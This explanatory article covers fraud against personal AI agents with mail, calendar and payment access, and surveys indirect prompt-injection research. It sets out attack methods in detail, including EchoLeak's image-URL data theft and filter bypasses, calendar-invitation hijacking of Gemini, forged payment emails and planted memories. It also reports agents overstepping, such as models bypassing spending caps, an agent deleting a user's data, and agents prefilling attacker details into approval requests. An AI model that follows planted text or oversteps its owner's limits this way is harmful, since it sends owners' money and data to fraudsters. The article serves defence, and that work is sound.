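# Fraud against AI agents that can use a person's calendar, messages and payments

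## What does a personal AI agent do, and what access does it need?

A personal AI agent carries out tasks for one person using that person's accounts and tools. A chatbot can suggest hotels, but a personal agent can also book one, pay for it, and add the dates to the person's calendar. Programmers had been running such agents for a while before autumn 2026, when Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots brought them to ordinary users.

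Fraud against a personal agent is an attempt to use the agent's access against its owner. A fraudster may only need to place text or an offer where the agent will come across it, such as in an email, web page or shop listing, to get it to send, reveal or buy something the owner didn't ask for. This doesn't require stealing a password or contacting the owner. The harm depends mostly on what the agent can access at the time.

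### The loop

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot open a mailbox or charge a card. Developers therefore surround it with ordinary software and give it a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the details it requires. A tool for sending email, for instance, requires a recipient, a subject and a body. The agent then works in rounds:

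1. The model reads its context, which is all the text in front of it: the developer's instructions, the user's request, notes from earlier conversations and the results of previous rounds.
2. The model writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request that software carry out some action, such as sending an email or paying a bill.
3. Software outside the model receives the tool call and checks it against whatever rules the developer has set. It then carries out the call, refuses it, or asks the user first.
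4. The software adds the result to the context as more text, and the next round begins.

A single errand can take dozens of rounds. Some tools can do more than others. In 2025 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a visual browser, a simpler text browser, a command line and direct access to other services' programming interfaces. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the model picks the tool that suits the job, so it might fetch calendar entries through a programming interface and read a long article in the text browser.

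The surrounding software holds the keys to the user's accounts, so a developer can keep passwords away from the model and add a check before a proposed action is carried out. The last step is more worrying, because whatever the software fetches goes into the same context as the user's own request. Much of it is untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote.

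A dot can monitor its owner's email while the owner is away, according to *ChatGPT's Dots Reach Plus and the UK* from the technology site KBY Technologies. A stranger's message may therefore enter the dot's context while the owner is asleep.

### Booking a hotel

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon for a conference in March for about €400, pay for it and add it to their calendar. This is an ordinary request. OpenAI advertises dots for travel arrangements, among other uses, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, and Meta advertises Muse for them too.

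The agent first opens the calendar entry, because the request gives neither the exact dates nor the address of the venue. It therefore needs access to the details of entries, not just to free and busy hours. Next it searches the web for rooms, which requires no account but fills its context with pages written by hotels, booking sites and anonymous reviewers. It can then compare the offers without new access, although it might look through old booking emails to see what its user liked last time.

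The user's flight lands at midnight, and the best hotel does not state when its front desk closes, so the agent emails to ask. For this it needs permission to send messages in the user's name and to read the reply. It then fills in the booking form, which requires a name, a billing address and a means of payment, and pays €400 from the user's account. Finally, it finds the confirmation email and creates a calendar entry.

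| Step | What the step needs | What the permission typically covers |
|---|---|---|
| Find dates and venue | One calendar entry | Every entry, past and future |
| Search for rooms | Web search and a browser | Any public page |
| Compare offers | Text already in the context | Nothing further, or old mail if the agent looks for preferences |
| Ask the hotel about late arrival | One email out, one reply in | The whole mailbox, and mail to any recipient |
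| Book and pay | One charge of €400 to one hotel | The card up to its limit, unless the payment method sets a lower one |
| Save the confirmation | One email and one new calendar entry | The whole mailbox, and changes to any entry |

A fraudster who gains control of the agent can use everything in the right-hand column. The columns differ partly because services offer only broad permissions. Gmail, for example, has one permission for reading mail and another for sending it, but none for reading only the mail from a particular hotel. An agent's maker can add tighter limits in its own software. Meta has added some to Muse, whose permissions can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

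### Reading, acting, and for how long

The products separate permission to read from permission to act. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that users decide whether the agent can only read mail or can also send it. One connection can grant several permissions. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), ChatGPT's link to iCloud calendar lets it read, schedule and update events, and its link to iCloud mail lets it search and read messages, manage drafts, look up contacts and send email.

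Read access is mostly safe as long as the agent has no way to pass on what it has read. But an agent can send information out through almost any tool that lets it act, including email, web forms and even the address of a page it asks a server to load. An agent with "read only" access to a mailbox can therefore still leak emails if the user leaves its browser switched on.

Access also differs in how long it lasts. Access for one task ends when the task does, while standing access lasts until somebody withdraws it or it expires. Logins tend to give standing access. When a user approves a saved login for a ChatGPT dot, the dot stays signed in to that site until the session expires, so one approval covers many visits, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages.

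Standing access is much of what the companies are selling. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and, with approval, asks for a refund. An agent whose access ended at the checkout could not notice the price cut. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, the campaign group Privacy International argued that these services become more useful the more data they can access, which tempts their makers to remove controls.

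An agent's access also grows over time. When the reviewer John Voorhees set up a dot at its launch, it could use only its own virtual computer, and it asked for each further tool when a task required it. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees praises this pacing for making the requests feel natural. The design is good, but it can also lead a person to grant access to nearly everything within a few weeks.

### Three ways into an account

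The tidiest way to let an agent read or act in an outside service, such as a mailbox, is through a link called a connector. When a user connects a Gmail account, Google shows its own sign-in page with a list of the permissions that the agent's maker has requested. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token, which lets software use the account without the password. The agent's software attaches the token to every request, and Google can reject a request that falls outside the agreed permissions. The user can cancel the token without changing the password or affecting other apps.

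Plenty of small hotels have no connector, and neither do many shops. Where a service has no public programming interface, Muse can use a browser with login details that the user supplies, as the technology site tbreak reports. After a login, the site leaves a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that marks it as signed in, and from then on the site treats each click as the owner's. There is no list of permissions here. Anything the owner could do by clicking, the agent can in principle do too, including changing the delivery address or opening the page of saved cards. (Some businesses object to the whole practice. Axios notes that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.)

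An agent's access depends partly on which browser it uses. Muse and dots each have their own browser, which runs on their maker's computers and contains only the logins the user has added. An agent inside a person's everyday browser starts with access to every site where that person is already signed in, possibly including their bank.

The crudest way to give an agent access is to type a password or card number into the conversation. The secret then stays in the model's context, where a later mistake can expose it, and no permission list limits how it can be used. A card number works at most online shops until the bank replaces the card. The large companies are trying to move users away from this method. Meta stores Muse's credentials where the software can use them but the model cannot see them. For dots, OpenAI supports saved logins from the password manager 1Password and does not show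 those passwords to the model. Xcelcor adds that this protection does not cover a password pasted into the chat.

Hiding a password from the model protects the password but does much less to protect the account, because the model still works inside a signed-in session. A bad tool call there does the same harm whether or not the model has seen the login details.

### The products in December 2026

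Meta launched its AI agent Muse in the US in September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*, its connections include email, calendars, health and fitness services, smart-home devices, shopping, music and events, and it also draws on Instagram and Facebook to learn about its user. It pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a one-time card for the purchase. A separate program checks what Muse does on the internet, and Muse asks its user before it sends an email or buys anything. Muse has since launched in Canada and the UK. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting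 scheme.

OpenAI announced dots, which are agents inside ChatGPT, on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". At first a dot on a personal account required the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. On December 2 OpenAI extended dots to the $20 Plus plan and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. A dot can use email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud, files in Google Drive, and services such as OpenTable and Instacart. Its owner can also let it operate a Mac. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that each dot will soon have its own email address, so that people can copy it into a conversation about scheduling. Strangers will also be able to write to that address.

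Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which hides the real card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The wallet is currently available only in the US, so a European user who wants the Lisbon room would have to pay another way, for example by taking over the browser at checkout.

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that people install on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app. No company controls what it can access. Unless its owner restricts it, it can reach everything the owner's account on that computer can, including files and the command line. It is popular with programmers but not widely used by others. In its best-known mishap, which did not involve fraud, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email.

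The remaining group is agents built into web browsers like Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, both released in 2025. These agents can click and type in pages where the user is signed in. They need few connectors because the browser already holds the user's login sessions.

Usage figures exist mainly for Muse, and they measure different things. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). By November 9 the figure had passed 11 million, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Fewer people use Muse regularly. Internal data from around the start of October showed just over 3 million people giving it at least one prompt a week and over 4 million using it in some way, according to The Information's *Meta's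 Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users is for ChatGPT as a whole and doesn't show how many people have a dot.

### Why the combination is worse than its parts

KBY Technologies worries that dots will have "permissions that grow quietly", where each connection looks harmless by itself until one assistant has access to email, calendar and files. The worry is sound because of how people use these accounts.

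Most websites let a customer who has forgotten a password reset it through an emailed link, and many also send login codes by email. An agent that can read its owner's mailbox and operate a browser therefore has a way into shops and services that the owner never connected to it. OpenAI makes the user take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, which prevents some of this access. This does not help if the agent passes a login code to someone else, who can then use it in their own browser.

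Outsiders can add entries to a user's calendar. Depending on the settings, a stranger's invitation appears there before the user has accepted it. So the first step of the hotel booking can also bring in untrusted content, even though it seemed to involve only the user's own data.

Fraud that uses an agent's access to messages can also harm the people who receive them, even if they have never used an agent. A message from the user's real account carries the user's name and often continues an existing conversation, so the recipient has little reason to doubt it. A hotel will change a reservation in response to such a message, and a friend may well lend money.

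Payment access is also more useful to a fraudster who has seen the user's mailbox. Knowing the hotel, dates and price of a real booking, the fraudster can ask for a €400 "deposit" that matches it, instead of sending a generic demand for money.

Separating an agent's powers removes most of the danger. A hostile email can't make an agent leak data if the agent has no way to send anything out, and an outsider can't manipulate an agent that makes payments but reads only its owner's words. The Lisbon booking can't be done with the powers separated, at least not in one simple loop, because the agent has to read strangers' pages and a stranger's email while it has the calendar in its context and access to the card.

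## How can an email or web page redirect an agent?

An email or web page can redirect an agent because the model receives it as text in its context, just as it receives the user's request. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for placing text in untrusted content to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent, but leaves the text in a mailbox, calendar or web page for the agent to read during an ordinary task.

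### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until its message or tool call is complete. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

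Developers use special markers to show where the user's words begin and where a tool's result begins, and they train the model to obey the user and treat the result as information. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the model follows them only because training examples taught it to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

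Databases have a similar weakness, but programmers know how to fix it. Suppose a hotel's website looks up guests by surname. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a surname can make the database delete its records. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database then treats whatever arrives for the blank as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

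A language model does not have separate inputs for instructions and data. In 2022 the programmer Simon Willison hoped that developers would get them, but by April 2023 he thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared representation without enforced separation.

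The labels fail partly because models also judge whose words they are reading by the style of the text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this effect. They put identical text inside different role markers and trained a small classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. When they marked text written in a user's style as a tool's result, the classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent when the planted command scored lowest as the user's words to 70 percent when it scored highest. The four models they probed were open and of moderate size, so the figures may not apply to the models behind Muse or dots.

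Developers can't solve this by forbidding the model to follow any instruction it finds in content. The hotel's page may say that guests arriving after 11 p.m. must fill in a form, and the user wants the agent to fill it in. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, several American universities and other companies, accepts that agents often should take new instructions from what they read. But agents lack a dependable way to decide when this is safe. "Fill in the late-arrival form" and "pay the deposit here" look much alike. They differ in whether the writer is entitled to ask, which the agent can't establish from the text alone.

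### Where the name comes from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation if the sentence to be translated told it to write something else. GPT-3 did this even when the request warned it about such tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. (Others had noticed the flaw earlier. A company called Preamble had reported it privately to OpenAI in May.)

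In those first examples the attacker typed the text into the model's input. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the victim is the person using the model. Greshake and colleagues built mock assistants on GPT-4 with search, email and memory tools, and also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat on pages they had prepared. Planted instructions steered the models, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat accepted instructions from a page even when it would have blocked the same instructions from the user. The paper gives individual examples but no success rates, and the models it tested are long obsolete, but its list of possible harms has held up well.

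According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as a direct command added to a Wikipedia article, but the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretences. They look like plausible work emails, with a reason for the request and a claim that somebody has authorised it. These are much harder to filter, because a filter can look for commands to disregard instructions, but to catch a forged business email it has to detect a lie, often without the necessary facts.

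### A forged message about the hotel

In the Lisbon booking, the agent has found a room and emailed the hotel about the midnight arrival. A fraudster has broken into the hotel's email account and replies from its real address. The fraudster says that a late arrival is no problem and that the hotel's payment details have changed, then asks for the €400 through a new payment page.

The agent opens the reply because the user's task requires it. Its context now contains a request to book and pay for a room, an email from the hotel, and directions for paying. The model treats the directions as the next step of the task and writes a tool call to pay €400. The surrounding software lets the payment go through on the user's card because the amount is as expected and the user started the task. The agent then adds the dates to the calendar and reports that the room is booked, and the user may not learn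 until March that there is no booking.

The fraud could have failed at several points:

1. **Delivery.** A spam filter may remove the message, or the agent's software may admit mail only from senders the user knows. Neither is much use here, because the message comes from the hotel's own account.
2. **Reading.** The message does nothing until the agent opens it. An agent looking for one particular reply will miss most forged mail, but a dot that monitors the whole inbox may read all of it.
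3. **The model's response.** The model may ignore the new directions or ask the user about them. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Those attacks mostly tried to extract information from a conversation, however, and a payment that the user has requested gives a model less reason to refuse.
4. **The software's check.** Ordinary software can compare the payee with the hotel that the user chose. A €400 spending limit would not help, since the amount is correct. Limits that the agent itself can change are weaker still: researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).
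5. **The approval request.** The user may notice the unfamiliar payee. But the agent prepares the request, and it may do so with the fraudster's details. This happened in Princeton experiments that d’Oleire Uquillas describes in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*: the agent dutifully asked for permission, with the attacker's address already filled in as the default.
6. **The payment.** The bank may block the transfer, or the user may recover the money afterwards.

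The fraudster has to get past all six, but can try many times at almost no cost. If one forged message in 1,000 led to a €400 payment, 100,000 messages would bring in €40,000.

How the user words the task also matters. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against broad orders such as "review my inbox and do whatever is needed". After such an order, paying an invoice that arrived by email could well be what the user wanted, whereas any payment would be out of place if the user had asked only for a summary of today's mail.

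### The confused deputy

The fraudster in Lisbon has no right to charge the user's card but gets the agent, which has that right, to do it. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when a party that lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority.

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in that directory. The compiler overwrote the file using its own permission, which the customer lacked, and the billing records were lost. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters",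 and it had no way to specify which master's authority it was using when it opened a file.

Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would write the debugging output using the capability that the customer had supplied, and no customer had a capability for the billing file.

The remedy is harder to apply to an agent, because the model would have to label a tool call as serving either the user or whoever wrote an email. It would base that label on the same mixed context that misled it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

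David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes somebody's text, it should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the Lisbon agent would lose its ability to pay as soon as it opened the hotel's reply. This would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the booking unless another part of the system could make the payment.

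### Stealing data and stealing money

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, which can lead the agent to send the private data to the attacker. The theft fails if any of the three is missing, so Willison advises users to avoid combining them.

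An agent that reads untrusted content and can make payments is exposed to payment fraud, even if it can't access private data. For example, if an agent has a browser and a card but no access to the user's mailbox or calendar, a page it reads while comparing rooms can still direct it to a fraudulent checkout. The attacker only wants the money, so they don't need the user's secrets. Keeping a shopping agent away from private data is still worthwhile because it protects that data, but it doesn't prevent payment fraud.

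Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's broader *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. Meta's diagram at first marked every pair as safe, but Willison objected that an agent that processes untrustworthy inputs and can change things can do harm without accessing private data.

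Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". A payment card is surely a sensitive system by that definition, so an agent that reads web pages and can pay already has all three properties. Meta's own example of a travel assistant must get a person's confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. The disagreement is mostly about wording, but a developer who takes the second property to mean only private data would wrongly conclude that a shopping agent needs no supervision.

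### What an attacker may want

Fraudsters can use the same mechanism for several purposes, depending on what the agent can do.

| Aim | What the agent must be able to do, besides reading untrusted content | How it could happen around the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Take data | Read private data and send something out | The agent copies passport details from an old email into a web form |
| Send money | Pay | The €400 goes to the fraudster |
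| Take over an account | Read login or password-reset emails and pass them on | The fraudster gets into the user's account at a booking site |
| Impersonate the user | Send messages | A colleague at the conference receives a request for a loan |
| Plant a false memory | Save notes for later tasks | The agent records a fraudulent page as the hotel's usual way to take payment |

Willison describes an email that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them, so that the owner sees nothing unusual in the inbox. Once the fraudster has used those messages to set a new password, disconnecting the agent does not give the owner the account back.

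The attack can spread when an agent impersonates its owner. Meta gives the example of an agent that sends phishing messages to its owner's friends. If the friends have agents too, the messages can carry the planted instructions, and each deceived agent passes them on to its own owner's contacts. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues got a mock email assistant to spread instructions this way.

An attacker can plant a false memory by getting an instruction into the notes an agent keeps from earlier conversations. The instruction can take effect weeks later, during a task that involves no hostile content, and it remains even if the user deletes the original email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which text in an untrusted document or website planted a memory in ChatGPT's Mac app that made it send the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. In the Princeton experiments,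 a planted memory diverted another user's legitimate cryptocurrency transfer, and even the strongest models tested, which are now old, followed false memories more than half the time.

Some attackers only want to make a sale. Willison's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying that attackers' aims range from biasing an agent's opinion while it shops to getting it to leak private email or credentials. A biased choice is hard to detect because the user still receives a real product or room.

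### How it compares with phishing

OpenAI describes prompt injection as social engineering aimed at an AI and compares it with phishing, in which a fraudster tricks a person into giving up information or money. OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection, like scams on people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The technology site The Decoder called the comparison misleading.

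A forged message about payment details could fool a busy person as well as an agent. Part of the defence is also similar for both. OpenAI points out that a company expects customers to mislead some of its support staff, so its systems limit the refunds that any employee can give.

People and agents are fooled in different ways, though. Someone who falls for a phishing email knows that it came from outside. If Ye and colleagues are right, a model may process the email's words as if the user had written them. An agent can also read text that a page hides from human eyes, so its owner could look at the same page and find nothing wrong. A user's own experience with scams therefore offers little protection when the agent reads the mail. According to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank, fraudsters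 now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help.

Scale also favours the attacker, because a fraudster can open an account with the same agent that the victims use, try messages until one works, and then send that one to everyone. This is harder to do with people, since a story that fools one person may not fool the next.

Unlike people, agents don't get tired, and they can compare a new payee with years of old invoices in seconds. OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to resist social engineering better than a human worker would. A company that runs an agent for millions of people can also spot a new attack on some of them and block it for the rest. Willison, who is otherwise sceptical of OpenAI's safeguards, thinks this should leave each new attack only a short time to work, although the block comes too late for the first users attacked.

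## What attacks have been demonstrated, and what has happened in practice?

Researchers have used emails, calendar invitations and web pages to make commercial AI assistants leak private data, send messages and hand over card details. There is much less evidence of actual crime. Live websites contain instructions for agents to send money, and in May 2026 an attacker took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency by misleading two AI systems. But as of early December 2026, no public report confirms that a consumer has lost money because planted text misled their personal agent.

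Security researchers usually test an attack on their own accounts, tell the company privately, and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Several of the attacks below have therefore been fixed. They remain relevant because each fix blocked only one method of attack, and the model still processes instructions and data as a single stream of text.

### Email

The security company Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak attack in January 2025. The attack required a single email and worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. But the employee did have to ask Copilot for something, such as a summary of recent mail. Copilot then searched for relevant material and put the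 attacker's email into its context alongside internal documents.

Copilot could not send email, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. The planted instructions were for Copilot to include an image in its answer and write confidential details into the image's web address. When the employee's software displayed the answer, it automatically fetched the image, and the request sent the details to the attacker's server.

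Microsoft had defences against this, and Aim Security got past all of them. A classifier meant to spot planted instructions missed these because the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter for outside links missed this one because of its format. The software would load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch pages from any site. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

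Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as a "real-world" exploit, which is fair in that it worked on a product companies were paying for. However, Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, and there is no record of anyone using the flaw to steal.

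A related flaw called ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that reads many sources and writes a report. If the user had connected Gmail, invisible text in an email could make the tool search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing that data. Because the request came from OpenAI's computers, the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might show no trace of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there were no known victims.

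Attacks of this kind still worked a year later. In August 2026, researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). In the same week, another team showed that xAI's chatbot Grok would leak users' chats and other personal information. The team had reported the attack to xAI in June, but it still worked when Ars Technica published its article.

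All of these attacks took information. To study attacks on money without risking any, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working imitations of more than 50 environments, including Gmail, Google Calendar and PayPal, in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They then had an AI attacker target agents using these imitations. The attacker varied its messages and where it placed them, and learned from its failures.

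In one case, an attacker planted three messages. An email asked for a change to the user's emergency contact, and a Slack message asked for a deposit to be sent to that contact. A calendar note asked the agent to work through the user's to-do list, which by then included both requests. The agent did so and paid the attacker. Because no single message looked like theft, a filter that examined each one separately would probably not have stopped any of them.

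Another attack used a forged email thread in which the user appeared to have already approved the release of confidential customer data. The agent took the thread as consent and sent the data out. This is another confused deputy attack, but here the agent looked for permission and found the approval the attacker had forged.

Chen and colleagues found agents easier to mislead in email, chat and calendars than in payment, shopping and travel services, where the models seem to be more careful. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attack on the to-do list began with messages and ended with a payment. Some agents also refused a harmful action only after carrying it out, probably because they had requested several tool calls at once.

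These tests ran on general agent software, including OpenClaw, inside simulated accounts, so there was no single flaw for a company to fix. The researchers also selected attacks that worked, so the cases show what a patient attacker could do, but not how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed.

### Calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini, on the web and on a phone, and Google Assistant. In most of their experiments, they put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The victim then asked the assistant an everyday question, such as what was on the calendar that week, and the assistant read the title along with the real appointments.

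Google had already tried to stop one part of the assistant from misusing another. For example, the part that read the calendar could not switch on the heating, because only a central model could call on the part that controlled the home. But the calendar part passed its results, including the planted text, to the central model. The text told the assistant to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then act, so the attack took effect a turn after the assistant had read the invitation.

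The researchers used this method to make Gemini delete an appointment, turn on a boiler and open the windows of a flat. They also made it join a Zoom call that broadcast the user's video, and send the titles of six meetings to an outside website. A similar attack through an email's subject line leaked the subject of another email. All the accounts belonged to the researchers.

The paper lists 14 attacks but relies on an earlier demonstration for one of them, disinformation. It also states that an attacker could use its spam method for phishing. None of the experiments took money. The researchers scored only phishing as able to cost the victim more than $100.

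The researchers nevertheless rated 73 percent of the threats as high to critical, largely because the attacks were so easy. An attacker needed a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day to prepare. These ratings are judgements, as is the researchers' estimate that good defences would lower the risk to between very low and medium. For that estimate, they assumed how hard the defences would be to beat and did not test them with attacks.

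Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. Before the paper came out, Google added more requests for confirmation, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's own products.

An attacker's invitation has to reach the user's calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues suspect that most people keep the default setting. They add that Google warns users that the "known senders" option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. The option also does not block invitations from a colleague or former partner who is already a known sender.

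Choosing a reputable booking site would not protect the Lisbon user from such an invitation, because the agent reads the calendar first.

### Web pages

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tested whether a web page could make an agent give away its owner's card number. They used Anthropic's Computer Use, an early agent that could operate a computer, and gave it card details and an address. They built a convincing website for a made-up refrigerator and advertised the product in Reddit posts. They made the product obscure so that real shoppers would be unlikely to find the posts.

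The user only had to ask the agent to shop for the refrigerator. Each post contained a link to the fraudulent website and an instruction to go there. The website asked for card details in exchange for product information. The agent gave up the details in 10 of 10 trials when the researchers started it at one of the posts, but refused in all 10 when they gave it the link to the website directly.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted the website because a well-known platform had led it there. But the post on that platform also contained an instruction, which the agent did not see when it received the link alone. Either the platform or the instruction could explain why the agent behaved differently in the two cases.

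The sample is also small. Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with any true success rate above about 70 percent, and that rate applies only to agents that have already reached the attacker's post. An attacker would still have to get people's agents to read such a post, for example by publishing many of them on busy pages.

Even so, the attacks needed little skill. The plainest posts, which had no pictures and gave the agent hardly any reason to visit the site, worked best. In a further experiment, the agent downloaded and ran a file from a deliberately suspicious website in all 10 trials. In another, it sent fraudulent emails from its owner's account in all 10 trials, asking the owner's parent for money or card details.

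The researchers had also attacked MultiOn, a commercial web agent, but its maker disabled the product before they could count the successful attacks. They do not report a fix for Computer Use. Their results are nearly two years old, and current models behave differently. Muse's one-time cards and ChatGPT Wallet also now keep the owner's real card number from the model, which would prevent this particular theft. A model misled by the website could still try to buy something from it.

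### Planted text on live websites

Laboratory attacks show that a method works but not whether criminals use it. To find out, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of these attacks, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It then used Gemini to classify each text by purpose and had people check the results.

Most of the texts were fairly harmless. Some were jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. In others, site owners tried to get certain information into AI summaries, have their business recommended, or keep AI systems away. A smaller number were attempts to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but these were crude, and the people behind them mostly seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers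 had published in 2025.

The malicious group grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the counts, so this could be a rise from 100 texts to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The period is only three months, and some of the change could come from differences in which pages the archive saved. The increase is a reason to keep tracking these texts, but it is almost no help in estimating how likely an agent is to meet a malicious page.

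For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. Site operators had written about four fifths of the instructions. Two additional sources brought the total to roughly 15,300 instructions, 95 percent of which came from 54 templates.

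The researchers also tested whether such texts work by asking 13 models to summarise a page, in 5,200 trials overall. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the planted instructions most often, in up to 8 percent of trials. When the page kept its original structure, which shows, for example, that a sentence comes from a hidden comment, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Summarising is easier to protect than purchasing, because it never requires the model to do what a page asks.

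Both searches probably miss the most dangerous texts. The attacks they found were crude partly because the searches started from stock phrases, which a forged request for payment need not contain. OpenAI has said that the most effective attacks now resemble ordinary persuasion, and EchoLeak's email was written to avoid sounding like a command to a machine. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private emails and calendar invitations.

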